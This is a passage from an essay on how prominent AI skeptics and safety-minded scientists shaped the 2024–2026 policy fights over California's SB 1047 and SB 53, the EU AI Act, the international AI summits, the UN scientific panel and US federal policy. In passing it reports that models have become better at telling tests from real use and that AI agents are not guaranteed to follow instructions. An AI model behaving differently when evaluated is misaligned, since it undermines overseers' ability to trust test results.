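On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna (Los Angeles Times, 2024), asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They said that it created unnecessary risks for the state's economy and did very little for public safety. In the passages quoted by the San Francisco Chronicle, they did not name any scientists. On 16 August Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement that also described Li as one of the world's leading thinkers on AI.

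On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly, that AI safety researchers disagreed about the scope, categories and definitions of their field, and that the state therefore lacked an "evidentiary basis" for so restrictive a law. This reasoning produces a stalemate, and few politicians have put it so plainly. But their argument doesn't show that the disagreement changed their minds. Both had already asked for a veto, and they kept their position after Wiener made amendments that they called great improvements.

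Lofgren and Eshoo did not cite Li in their letter either. They cited the linguist Emily Bender, who had told Lofgren's committee in 2023 that AI's present harms deserved more attention, and a paper by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe on the limits of the vocabulary of AI safety. Raji and Dobbe want safety research to include the people and institutions around a machine; they do not argue for doing less about safety. Lofgren and Eshoo also cited Mozilla's 2023 statement, which LeCun and Ng had signed, on the importance of openness. The citation was in a footnote, and the letter that reached the Speaker did not name LeCun or Ng.

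The congresswomen's use of a fourth source was weaker. They wrote that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had "debunked" a report of emergent abilities and sparks of general intelligence in language models. The three researchers had actually argued that abilities can appear to emerge suddenly because of how people score the tests. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently, then

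P(whole answer correct) = p^50

As p, the chance of getting each token right, rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99, the share of correct answers rises from 0.5% to 8% to 61%. Accuracy on each token improves gradually, but the ability to finish the task seems to appear suddenly. This helps explain why people were surprised, and could help them forecast the next such ability. It does not show that the ability is unreal, and a legislator worried about weapons has good reason to care whether a model can finish the task.

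NetChoice, whose members are technology companies, and seven other groups made a similar mistake in a letter to Newsom (NetChoice, 2024). The letter, which the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates to 27 August, cites "independent academic research" as concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". The words come from a news release about a study by researchers in Bath and Darmstadt. In the same release, one of the researchers said the results did not mean that AI was no threat at all. The finding also had little to do with SB 1047, because a model could help someone attack a power grid without teaching itself new skills or threatening human survival.

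Ng and LeCun campaigned more directly. Ng gave KQED a statement against the bill for *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, and according to an earlier KQED report, more than a million people had seen his post about the bill on X. Others may also have used his arguments without naming him. In its September letter, CCIA compared the bill to holding the designer of an engine above a certain horsepower responsible for any car later built with it. Ng had told the Senate almost the same thing about motors in 2023.

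LeCun signed Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Open Letter* (2024), which asked Newsom for a veto and had 228 signatures by mid-September. Three computer scientists with posts at Berkeley headed the list, and LeCun was listed as a professor at New York University, though he also worked for Meta, which opposed the bill. Most of the other signatories were founders, executives, engineers and investors, including three people from Andreessen Horowitz and its cryptocurrency arm. At least four people are on the list twice. Newsom could fairly have read the letter as a sign that respected academics opposed the bill, but not as a survey of their profession. One signatory, an associate at an investment firm, asked him to pause because there was "enough disagreement" among AI thinkers.

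The surviving texts show whom the bill's opponents chose to cite.

| Date in 2024 | Text | Authority cited |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Lofgren to Wiener | Kapoor and colleagues; Commerce Department |
| 7 and 9 August | CalChamber | Li; on 9 August also Lofgren |
| 16 August | Pelosi's statement | Li |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo to Rivas | Bender; Raji and Dobbe; Schaeffer and colleagues; Mozilla's statement |
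| 22 August | U.S. Chamber of Commerce to Newsom | Lofgren; Khanna |
| 27 August | NetChoice and seven other groups to Newsom | The eight House members; a news release on language models |
| 29 September | Newsom's veto message | No individual scientist |
| 29 September | Newsom's press release | Li and two other experts |

Li was most useful to people who wanted a famous name, while the House members with technical staff looked for papers. The later letters were also less independent than their number suggests. The U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren, and NetChoice's coalition cited the letter Lofgren had signed. To support its claim that academics opposed the bill, the coalition cited an analysis by Context Fund, one of its eight members.

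### How Bengio, Hinton and Russell answered

Newsom had heard from scientists who worry about catastrophic risk on the same day that Lofgren wrote to Wiener. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who included the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They pointed out that companies would assess their own risks, would not need a license, and would not be strictly liable, that is, liable for a catastrophe even if they had been careful. Bengio and Russell had asked the US Senate for licensing only a year earlier, so supporting a bill without it was a large concession to their opponents.

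The experts who supported the bill were persuasive about its costs. It applied to everyone who did business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters to Texas, and the large developers had already promised to do much of what it required. When the experts argued that AI was dangerous, they relied more on their standing. They wrote that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify precautions, and that they could say so with confidence because they were among the experts who understood these systems best. Their standing gave a governor who had just read Li little basis for a decision, because Li was also a respected expert.

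Bengio (2024) replied to Li in Fortune on 15 August with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He wrote that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control, an exception designed for open-source developers. But he also wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than today's. As an example of the danger, he cited an open model that people were using to make child sexual abuse images on a large scale and that its developer could no longer recall. Both scientists therefore expected the bill to put pressure on open releases of very capable models, which Li thought would ruin research. Bengio thought a democracy should decide how much risk to accept.

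A note under Bengio's article says that Wiener's office helped to arrange it, so politicians on both sides were recruiting scientists as well as listening to them. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told Pelosi and the House members that they should listen first to the experts who had laid the foundation of the field, and named Bengio and Hinton. But LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them for that work, wanted a veto. Gandhi was more convincing in answering Lofgren's objection that the bill forced companies to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. Gandhi replied that the bill did not force companies to follow it, and that the government had published guidance in July.

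### What Newsom said

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons in his veto message. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. This resembles Ng's complaint about horsepower and Li's about an arbitrary threshold, but it suggests regulating small models as well, which neither of them wanted. Li's main concern was to protect the people who build small models.

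Newsom's second reason was that the bill's rules didn't depend on whether a company was using AI in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. They would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Ng shared this view, but so did Cornyn in the Senate, the coalition around NetChoice and much of the industry, so the agreement doesn't show that Newsom got it from Ng.

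The third reason was evidence. Newsom wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, and praised federal experts for their work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The same eight-word phrase appears in Lofgren's letter to Wiener. It is distinctive enough that whoever drafted the veto message had probably read her letter, or CalChamber's alert of 9 August, which quoted it. Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024), repeating her position that any framework should rest on "empirical data".

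Lofgren cited Kapoor and Narayanan for her claim that the evidence was thin, and Newsom's office seems to have borrowed her language about evidence. This is the strongest sign of a link between the skeptics and the governor, and it involves Kapoor and Narayanan more than Li. But the office may have used her wording to explain a decision Newsom had already made. A copied phrase shows what the office had read, but it is weaker evidence of whether he would have decided differently had the office read something else.

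Newsom's veto message left out most of Li's case. It did not mention kill switches, open-source software, liability for other people's misuse or the needs of universities. Newsom knew of the open-source argument, because he had said at a conference in San Francisco on 17 September that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on that community. He apparently did not think it was the best public reason for a veto, perhaps because Wiener had already amended the bill to address part of it.

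Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His view of the danger was closer to Bengio's than to LeCun's. Pelosi's colleagues and OpenAI had argued that AI safety was the federal government's responsibility, but Newsom replied that a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

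### Companies, investors and ambition

Li's article can't have been the origin of Newsom's doubts, because he warned publicly against overregulating AI in May 2024, more than two months before it appeared. ALEC Action (2024), a conservative group that sent legislators a letter against the bill on 14 June, was already using the warning to support its case. Li could have prompted his doubts through private advice, since her institute at Stanford had worked with the state under an executive order he issued in September 2023, but no published record shows what she told him.

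Investors had also been campaigning against the bill for weeks. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained of "arbitrary obstacles" for the industry. The firm was answering his 1 July reply to its earlier public attacks. Four days later, Li published an article complaining of an arbitrary threshold and of harm to "little tech". Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in her start-up, had been promoting that slogan that summer. The same day, NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, sent its own objections to the Assembly. The similar wording doesn't show that anyone told Li what to write, but it makes it hard to separate a scientific objection from an investors' campaign.

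The largest companies mostly opposed the bill too, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) and The Verge reported, though Anthropic and Elon Musk leaned toward it. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He would have had an obvious reason to listen to them even if no scientists had opposed the bill.

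Many people expected Newsom to run for president, which would have given him another reason to avoid a fight with wealthy technology donors and with Pelosi, a powerful figure in his party. But the evidence for this motive is circumstantial, and ambition could also have been a reason to sign. Gandhi cited a poll in which 77% of likely California voters supported the bill. Campaigners' polls deserve some caution, but signing would not have been risky with voters even at half that level of support.

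In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They covered subjects such as deepfakes, the labeling of AI-generated content and the disclosure of training data, which suggests he wasn't simply doing what the industry asked. This record is consistent with either a governor who sincerely preferred to regulate particular uses of AI or one who was willing to mildly displease the leading laboratories but not to let the attorney general sue them over a catastrophe.

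A veto was likely even without the skeptical scientists, because the governor already had doubts and the companies, investors and senior members of his party in Congress opposed the bill. Li gave Newsom a way to veto a safety bill without appearing to dismiss safety. On the day of the veto, he announced in the first sentence of his press release that Li, the "godmother of AI," would help lead California's effort to write better rules. He also named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. He did not appoint Bengio or Russell, though Russell also works at Berkeley. Newsom was selective about which scientists he cited, and this may have made the veto easier to defend.

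### From the veto to SB 53

Choosing an expert who agrees with one decision does not guarantee that she will agree with the next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Li, Cuéllar, Chayes and their colleagues published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose much more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders assess the models. They wrote that the evidence of danger from biological and similar weapons, and of loss of control, had grown since their March draft. They also judged training computation the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds, though best combined with other measures, whereas Li had called a threshold of that kind arbitrary ten months earlier.

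Wiener used the report to support a new bill, SB 53. He said in a press release on the California State Senate website that the bill would turn the leading developers' voluntary commitments into law. Trade associations cited Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in arguing against it. In August 2025, CTA, which represents consumer technology companies, reminded Newsom that it had strongly supported his decision to veto "model-level AI regulation" (CTA, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

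| Duty | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it, publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it, publish it |
| Care | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | No general duty |
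| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Computing clusters | Operators check customers | No duty |
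| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 also has smaller penalties, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. According to the Assembly committee's June 2024 analysis, SB 1047's maximum for a first violation was 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million.

SB 53 is a revision of SB 1047, and many of the changes address objections in Li's article. It drops the kill switch and the duty of care that might have made developers liable for a stranger's misuse of open weights. Its revenue test gives universities and start-ups more protection. But it keeps the computation threshold and the premise that a state should regulate the developers of large models because of catastrophes that have not happened. Li had objected to particular rules and got most of them removed. A scientist who thought the danger imaginary would have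 gained little from the revision.

Companies had asked for many of the same changes as the experts, so their relative influence is easiest to judge from the provisions on which they disagreed. The experts recommended outside assessment of models, but SB 53 does not require it, so industry probably had more influence there. The experts also recommended public safety disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and Newsom accepted these even though trade associations opposed the bill. Li's clearest effect on California law may therefore have been to help SB 53 pass.

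## What did they change in Europe and at the international summits?

European negotiators agreed on rules for large AI models in December 2023, almost ten months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They set a compute threshold one-tenth of California's, although France, Germany and Italy had tried to exempt such models from the law. LeCun had signed a letter against the draft, and during the talks he sat on a committee that advised the French government. At the international summits that began in autumn 2023, governments gradually talked less about catastrophe and more about investment and access. More powerful people also wanted the weaker law and calmer tone that the skeptics sought.

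### The fight over foundation models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. A program that screens job applicants would face strict duties, and a spam filter almost none. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because one model can serve thousands of uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore added duties for the developers of foundation models, the general models that other companies adapt to particular tasks. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), talks between the Parliament, the Commission and the national governments were moving toward stricter rules for more powerful models until France, Germany and Italy turned against the idea in November.

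The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper, which Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) revealed on 19 November. Companies could choose whether to sign a code of conduct, which would bind those that signed but initially carry no sanctions, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* explains that signatories would publish a data sheet on each model with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Critics objected that nobody outside a company would check whether it kept its promises.

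The German, French and Italian governments argued that the risk lies in the applications of AI, not in the technology itself (Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarizes their paper). Ng told the US Senate almost the same thing 17 days after Euractiv's report. The resemblance is poor evidence that he or any other skeptic influenced them, because the Commission had built its 2021 draft of the AI Act on the same principle, and the governments could have taken the argument from the law they were negotiating.

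Taylor Wessing attributes their change of mind to pressure from domestic AI companies. The most prominent were Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder who had been France's digital minister until 2022, warned that the law could kill the company. President Emmanuel Macron seems to have shared the worry. Days after the final deal, he complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. This argument is about competition and doesn't depend on Hinton being wrong about extinction.

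Scientists on both sides wrote to officials. In April 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that compiles open data for training AI, asked the Parliament to protect open-source research, with support from the neural network pioneers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter. On 30 June more than 150 people, most of them executives of large European companies, warned that the Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. O and LeCun both signed that letter, and LeCun's name gave scientific weight to a case that industry was already making. On 28 November a group of AI experts told the German government that leaving out foundation models would make the law "a historic failure".

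The Commission then offered a compromise that, according to Taylor Wessing, kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarize their training data, and developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also test for systemic risks and reduce them. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching them. The three governments had wanted a code in place of binding duties. They got a code, but companies use it to show that they are meeting those duties.

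The threshold was no immediate threat to Mistral. Its only public model in November 2023 had about 7 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Mistral would have had to train it on

10^25 / (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 tokens

to reach the threshold, about 15 times as many as Meta later used for Llama 3.1. Mistral was defending the models it hoped to build.

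The law contains one revision that LAION and LeCun could welcome. It exempts developers who release a model's weights under a free license from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Meta and Mistral also wanted lighter rules for open models, so the exemption may not have been the scientists' doing. Bengio's influence is easier to identify, because he chaired one of the expert groups that wrote the code of practice, the one on how developers should reduce systemic risks. Mistral signed the finished code in 2025, but Meta, where LeCun was still chief AI scientist, refused.

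### LeCun's committee in Paris

The French government set up its committee on generative AI on 19 September 2023, two months before the three governments' paper became public. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive, chaired it. Its 15 members included LeCun, O and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral. The committee met weekly, and its members and staff heard from 600 experts and interested parties. It presented its conclusions in March 2024. The English edition of its report is the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024).

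The committee answered no to the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" but advised vigilance. It wrote that today's AI would not end humanity, and that an existential threat was still hypothetical and might never arise, so it could not be the "alpha and omega" of France's approach. Citing a study by the research organization RAND, the committee also wrote that generative AI did not appear to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search did. It expected machines to overtake people in more and more areas, but gradually. These views are close to LeCun's, but the text represents a majority consensus and the members gave it only their general approval, so nobody can tell which passages are his.

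The committee does not seem to have studied the opposing case very closely. It described the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on extinction, but its footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. It also said the statement had 60 signatories, when hundreds had signed.

The committee went further on international rules than LeCun usually does. It proposed a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It also said France needed to be able to evaluate the most advanced models to notice new dangers early. But of the roughly €27 billion in its five-year plan, it set aside only €15 million for evaluation, about 0.06%, compared with €7.7 billion for a European chip industry.

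The committee's report cannot have influenced France's position on the AI Act, because it appeared three months after the deal. Members could have advised ministers privately in the autumn, and Mensch and O had an obvious motive to do so. But the committee claims to have worked independently of the government, O had opposed the Parliament's draft months before the committee existed, and Germany and Italy took the same position without LeCun's help. So the committee probably agreed with French policy on the AI Act more than it shaped it. If any members persuaded the government, it was more likely O or Mensch than LeCun.

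### From Bletchley to the Security Council

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In a declaration published on the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The British government's list of participants names only organizations, including Meta, the Mozilla Foundation, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. The skeptics made their best-known contributions in public just before the summit, when Ng and LeCun accused large companies of spreading fear and signed Mozilla's statement on openness. These had little visible effect on the declaration, though its signatories agreed to consider proportionate, pro-innovation rules. The French committee later wrote that talk of existential risk had prevailed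 at the summit, while France had also emphasized AI's benefits.

LeCun and Li had a much better platform on 19 December 2024, when they briefed the UN Security Council. The meeting was a signature event of the US presidency of the Council, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. President Biden's government, which had required reports on large models, therefore put LeCun before the Council. Neither Bengio nor Hinton briefed the meeting. The country holding the presidency had a large say in which kind of expert the Council heard. When Britain held it in July 2023, four months before Bletchley, the outside experts were Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zeng warned of human extinction.

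At the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), Secretary-General António Guterres said that every moment of delay in setting up international guardrails increased the risk for everyone. LeCun then told the Council that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than "search engines and textbooks". He expected superintelligent systems, probably within a decade or two, but said they would remain under human control. He asked governments to help train a free, shared foundation model and to unify their rules so that the rules did not hinder open-source models. He cited 650 million downloads of Meta's own Llama models as evidence of demand.

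LeCun also said that current systems "cannot really reason or plan". The next day, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through hard problems step by step before answering. A diplomat who relied on LeCun to judge how fast AI was moving would have been badly prepared for 2025.

Li wanted governments to invest in public research and create a multilateral institute to set global norms for developing AI responsibly. She named bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as risks, and said much about their scale was unknown. She did not say whether AI might escape control. LeCun wanted international cooperation to clear obstacles for developers, and Li wanted it to produce standards as well, so a government could not simply follow both. They did not persuade Guterres to wait. He had asked for an international scientific panel on AI that morning, and the UN General Assembly created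 one eight months later.

### Paris and Delhi

The third summit, which France called the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, after one in Seoul. Bouverot, the committee's co-chair, was Macron's special envoy for organizing it, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). Safety became part of trust, one of the summit's five themes. The others were public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

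The committee's influence is much clearer here than in the AI Act. In March 2024 it had proposed nearly the same list of subjects for the summit, as well as an international fund for public-interest AI with about €500 million a year. In Paris, a partnership called Current AI announced a goal of $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year. Its leader, Martin Tisné, was also a member of the committee. These similarities show the influence of a committee of economists, executives and researchers, and LeCun was only one of its members. The committee's most demanding proposal, a World AI Organization, was not created.

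Li gave the opening speech, days after writing in the *Financial Times* that governments should base AI policy on "science, not science fiction". Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Li's presence helped France present the change of emphasis as good science, but the organizers had set the program before she spoke.

French industrial policy explains the change better. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France, much of it for data centers, and a host courting investors has little reason to open with the risk of extinction. The change was not an obvious way to please voters, since 68% of French respondents favored a pause in AI development in a survey that the committee cited. American pressure came too late to set the agenda, because France had chosen the summit's name and themes in 2024, while Biden was still president, but it may have affected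 the outcome. Vice President JD Vance used his speech to attack excessive regulation, and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did not address national security enough.

India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. By then US pressure was a more plausible influence than the scientists who dispute catastrophic risk, but many governments also had their own reasons to care about access. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story in The Standard, puts the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. A country with almost none of the remaining 10% may reasonably worry first about being left out, whatever it thinks of LeCun's arguments.

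### Did official assessments weaken the counter-experts?

At the end of the Bletchley summit, the British government announced that Bengio would lead an international report on the state of AI safety science. The participating countries would nominate an advisory panel. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit. Bengio had signed both appeals of 2023, so a skeptic could fairly question whether he should assess a dispute in which he had taken a side.

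Bengio dealt with this partly by bringing in people who disagreed with him. The senior advisers to the 2025 edition included Hinton and Russell, but also Narayanan and Gaël Varoquaux, a machine learning researcher who had sat on the French committee with LeCun. Bengio's team reported a broad consensus that AI at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. They also reported that experts disagreed about the next several years. Some found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so great.

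Only a month earlier, LeCun had told the Security Council that current AI posed no existential risk, and Bengio's team agreed with him on that point in their report. But LeCun had also said that superintelligence would stay under control, without mentioning that many of his colleagues doubted it. His speech might have left diplomats with the impression that researchers agreed on this, while the report recorded their disagreement. In the 2026 edition, Bengio's team again recorded disagreement about loss of control. They added that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

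The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, and Guterres recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel. In February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The UN's account of the session gives the result as 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. In March, the members elected Bengio as co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

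None of the best-known skeptics is a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* counts one member from France and two from the United States. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the French member, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, who also served on LeCun's committee. The Americans are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist, and Martha Palmer, a linguist, and neither has been prominent in the dispute. Members came from an open call that LeCun, Li and Ng may never have answered, so their absence doesn't show that the UN turned them away.

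The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Bengio went further in his own statement, saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That puts the burden of proof on developers, as he had asked the US Senate to do in 2023. A skeptic could agree and still reply that science offers no such guarantee for most technologies. Guterres told governments not to wait, but that is a judgment about how much risk to accept, and the panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy.

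The panel also answered politicians who, like Newsom, want clear evidence before they regulate. It said that such evidence may arrive too late to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If so, politicians who demand more proof are also deciding to accept the risk in the meantime.

These assessments have made it harder to dismiss worry about catastrophe as the eccentric concern of a few eminent people, but they have not made governments act on it. Bengio's successive reports offered more evidence of danger, while the summits they were written for paid less attention to safety. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the next one. Because the reports record the whole range of expert opinion, each government can also quote the part it likes.

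Official scientific panels have had more effect where a law gives them a task. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent experts can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can then impose the stricter duties on its developer even if the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The UN's experts can only publish their findings and report them to governments.

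## Did skeptical scientists drive the US federal turn away from AI safety in 2025?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order requiring developers to report their largest models to the government. Over the next eleven months, his administration told other governments to worry less about AI safety, renamed the federal AI Safety Institute, and backed several attempts to stop states from regulating AI. LeCun and Ng had attacked Biden's order and warned against similar laws since 2023, but the dates, the citations and the careers of the officials involved suggest that the change in policy had mostly other causes.

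### From the revocation to the December order

Trump revoked Biden's order in one line of a much longer document. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the federal code with legal notes, places the revocation at section 2(ggg), which would be the 59th item if the list is lettered in the usual way. This looks like a new president undoing his predecessor's policies, and nothing about it suggests a scientific review.

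Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of national policy. It required officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that aim, and to write an action plan within 180 days. Trump complained of barriers to innovation and wanted AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

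Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments in Paris on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". But *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as saying that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press that more than 60 nations backed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not sign.

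On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to promoting innovation and speed.

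Both had a point. The new center would still test models under voluntary agreements, as the old institute had, and the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are catastrophic risks of the kind California's SB 1047 covered. The list does not include loss of human control, the danger that most worries Bengio.

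The administration's next effort failed. In May, House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the president's budget bill. This was an attempt at preemption, a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had asked about Nashville musicians at Bengio's hearing, negotiated a shorter version with him but abandoned it because she thought it left children and artists unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The 99 included Cruz, who voted for removal once he had lost, so not all of them opposed the moratorium.

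Three weeks later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the introduction with David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wanted agencies to consider a state's AI rules before giving it discretionary AI funding, though they accepted that states could pass "prudent laws". They also asked for a "supportive environment" for open-weight models.

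In December, after Congress had again declined to preempt state laws, Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In this executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. A president can't repeal state laws this way, so the order was much weaker than the moratorium.

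### What the administration kept

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio also made proposals that Bengio could have made. They acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes the systems' behavior hard to predict, according to the text of *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies. They proposed a program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, to study how models work inside, how to control them, and how to make them withstand attack. They wanted federal agencies to develop the science of testing models, and they gave separate sections to biosecurity and to the national security risks of the most advanced systems.

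The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the AI Action Plan's treatment of interpretability, evaluations and technical standards. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe pointed out that these ideas would be familiar to anyone who works on AI safety, although officials had linked them to national security and did not use the phrase "AI safety". Most of them would take the form of guidance and voluntary tests. Even Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure lasted until July, according to Counsel Stack's notes.

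The federal government therefore dropped legal duties on developers but kept much of the safety research. If the skeptics had persuaded officials that catastrophe was a fantasy, it would be odd for them to spend public money on controlling AI systems. The result is closer to what Ng asked for in 2023, when he opposed rules on models and favored more safety research. But the two camps came closest to agreeing on support for that research, so its survival is no evidence that officials listened to Ng in particular.

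### The case for the scientists

The case for the scientists' influence begins with an argument of theirs that became part of the US government's official reasoning within two years. In October 2023 Ng and LeCun accused large companies of using fear of extinction to win rules that would shut out competitors. In Paris, Vance told the assembled leaders that those demanding the most aggressive regulation very often had an "incumbent advantage". He said politicians should ask whom a safety rule would benefit whenever a massive incumbent requests it. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio then quoted his warning about incumbents in the introduction to the Action Plan. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering.

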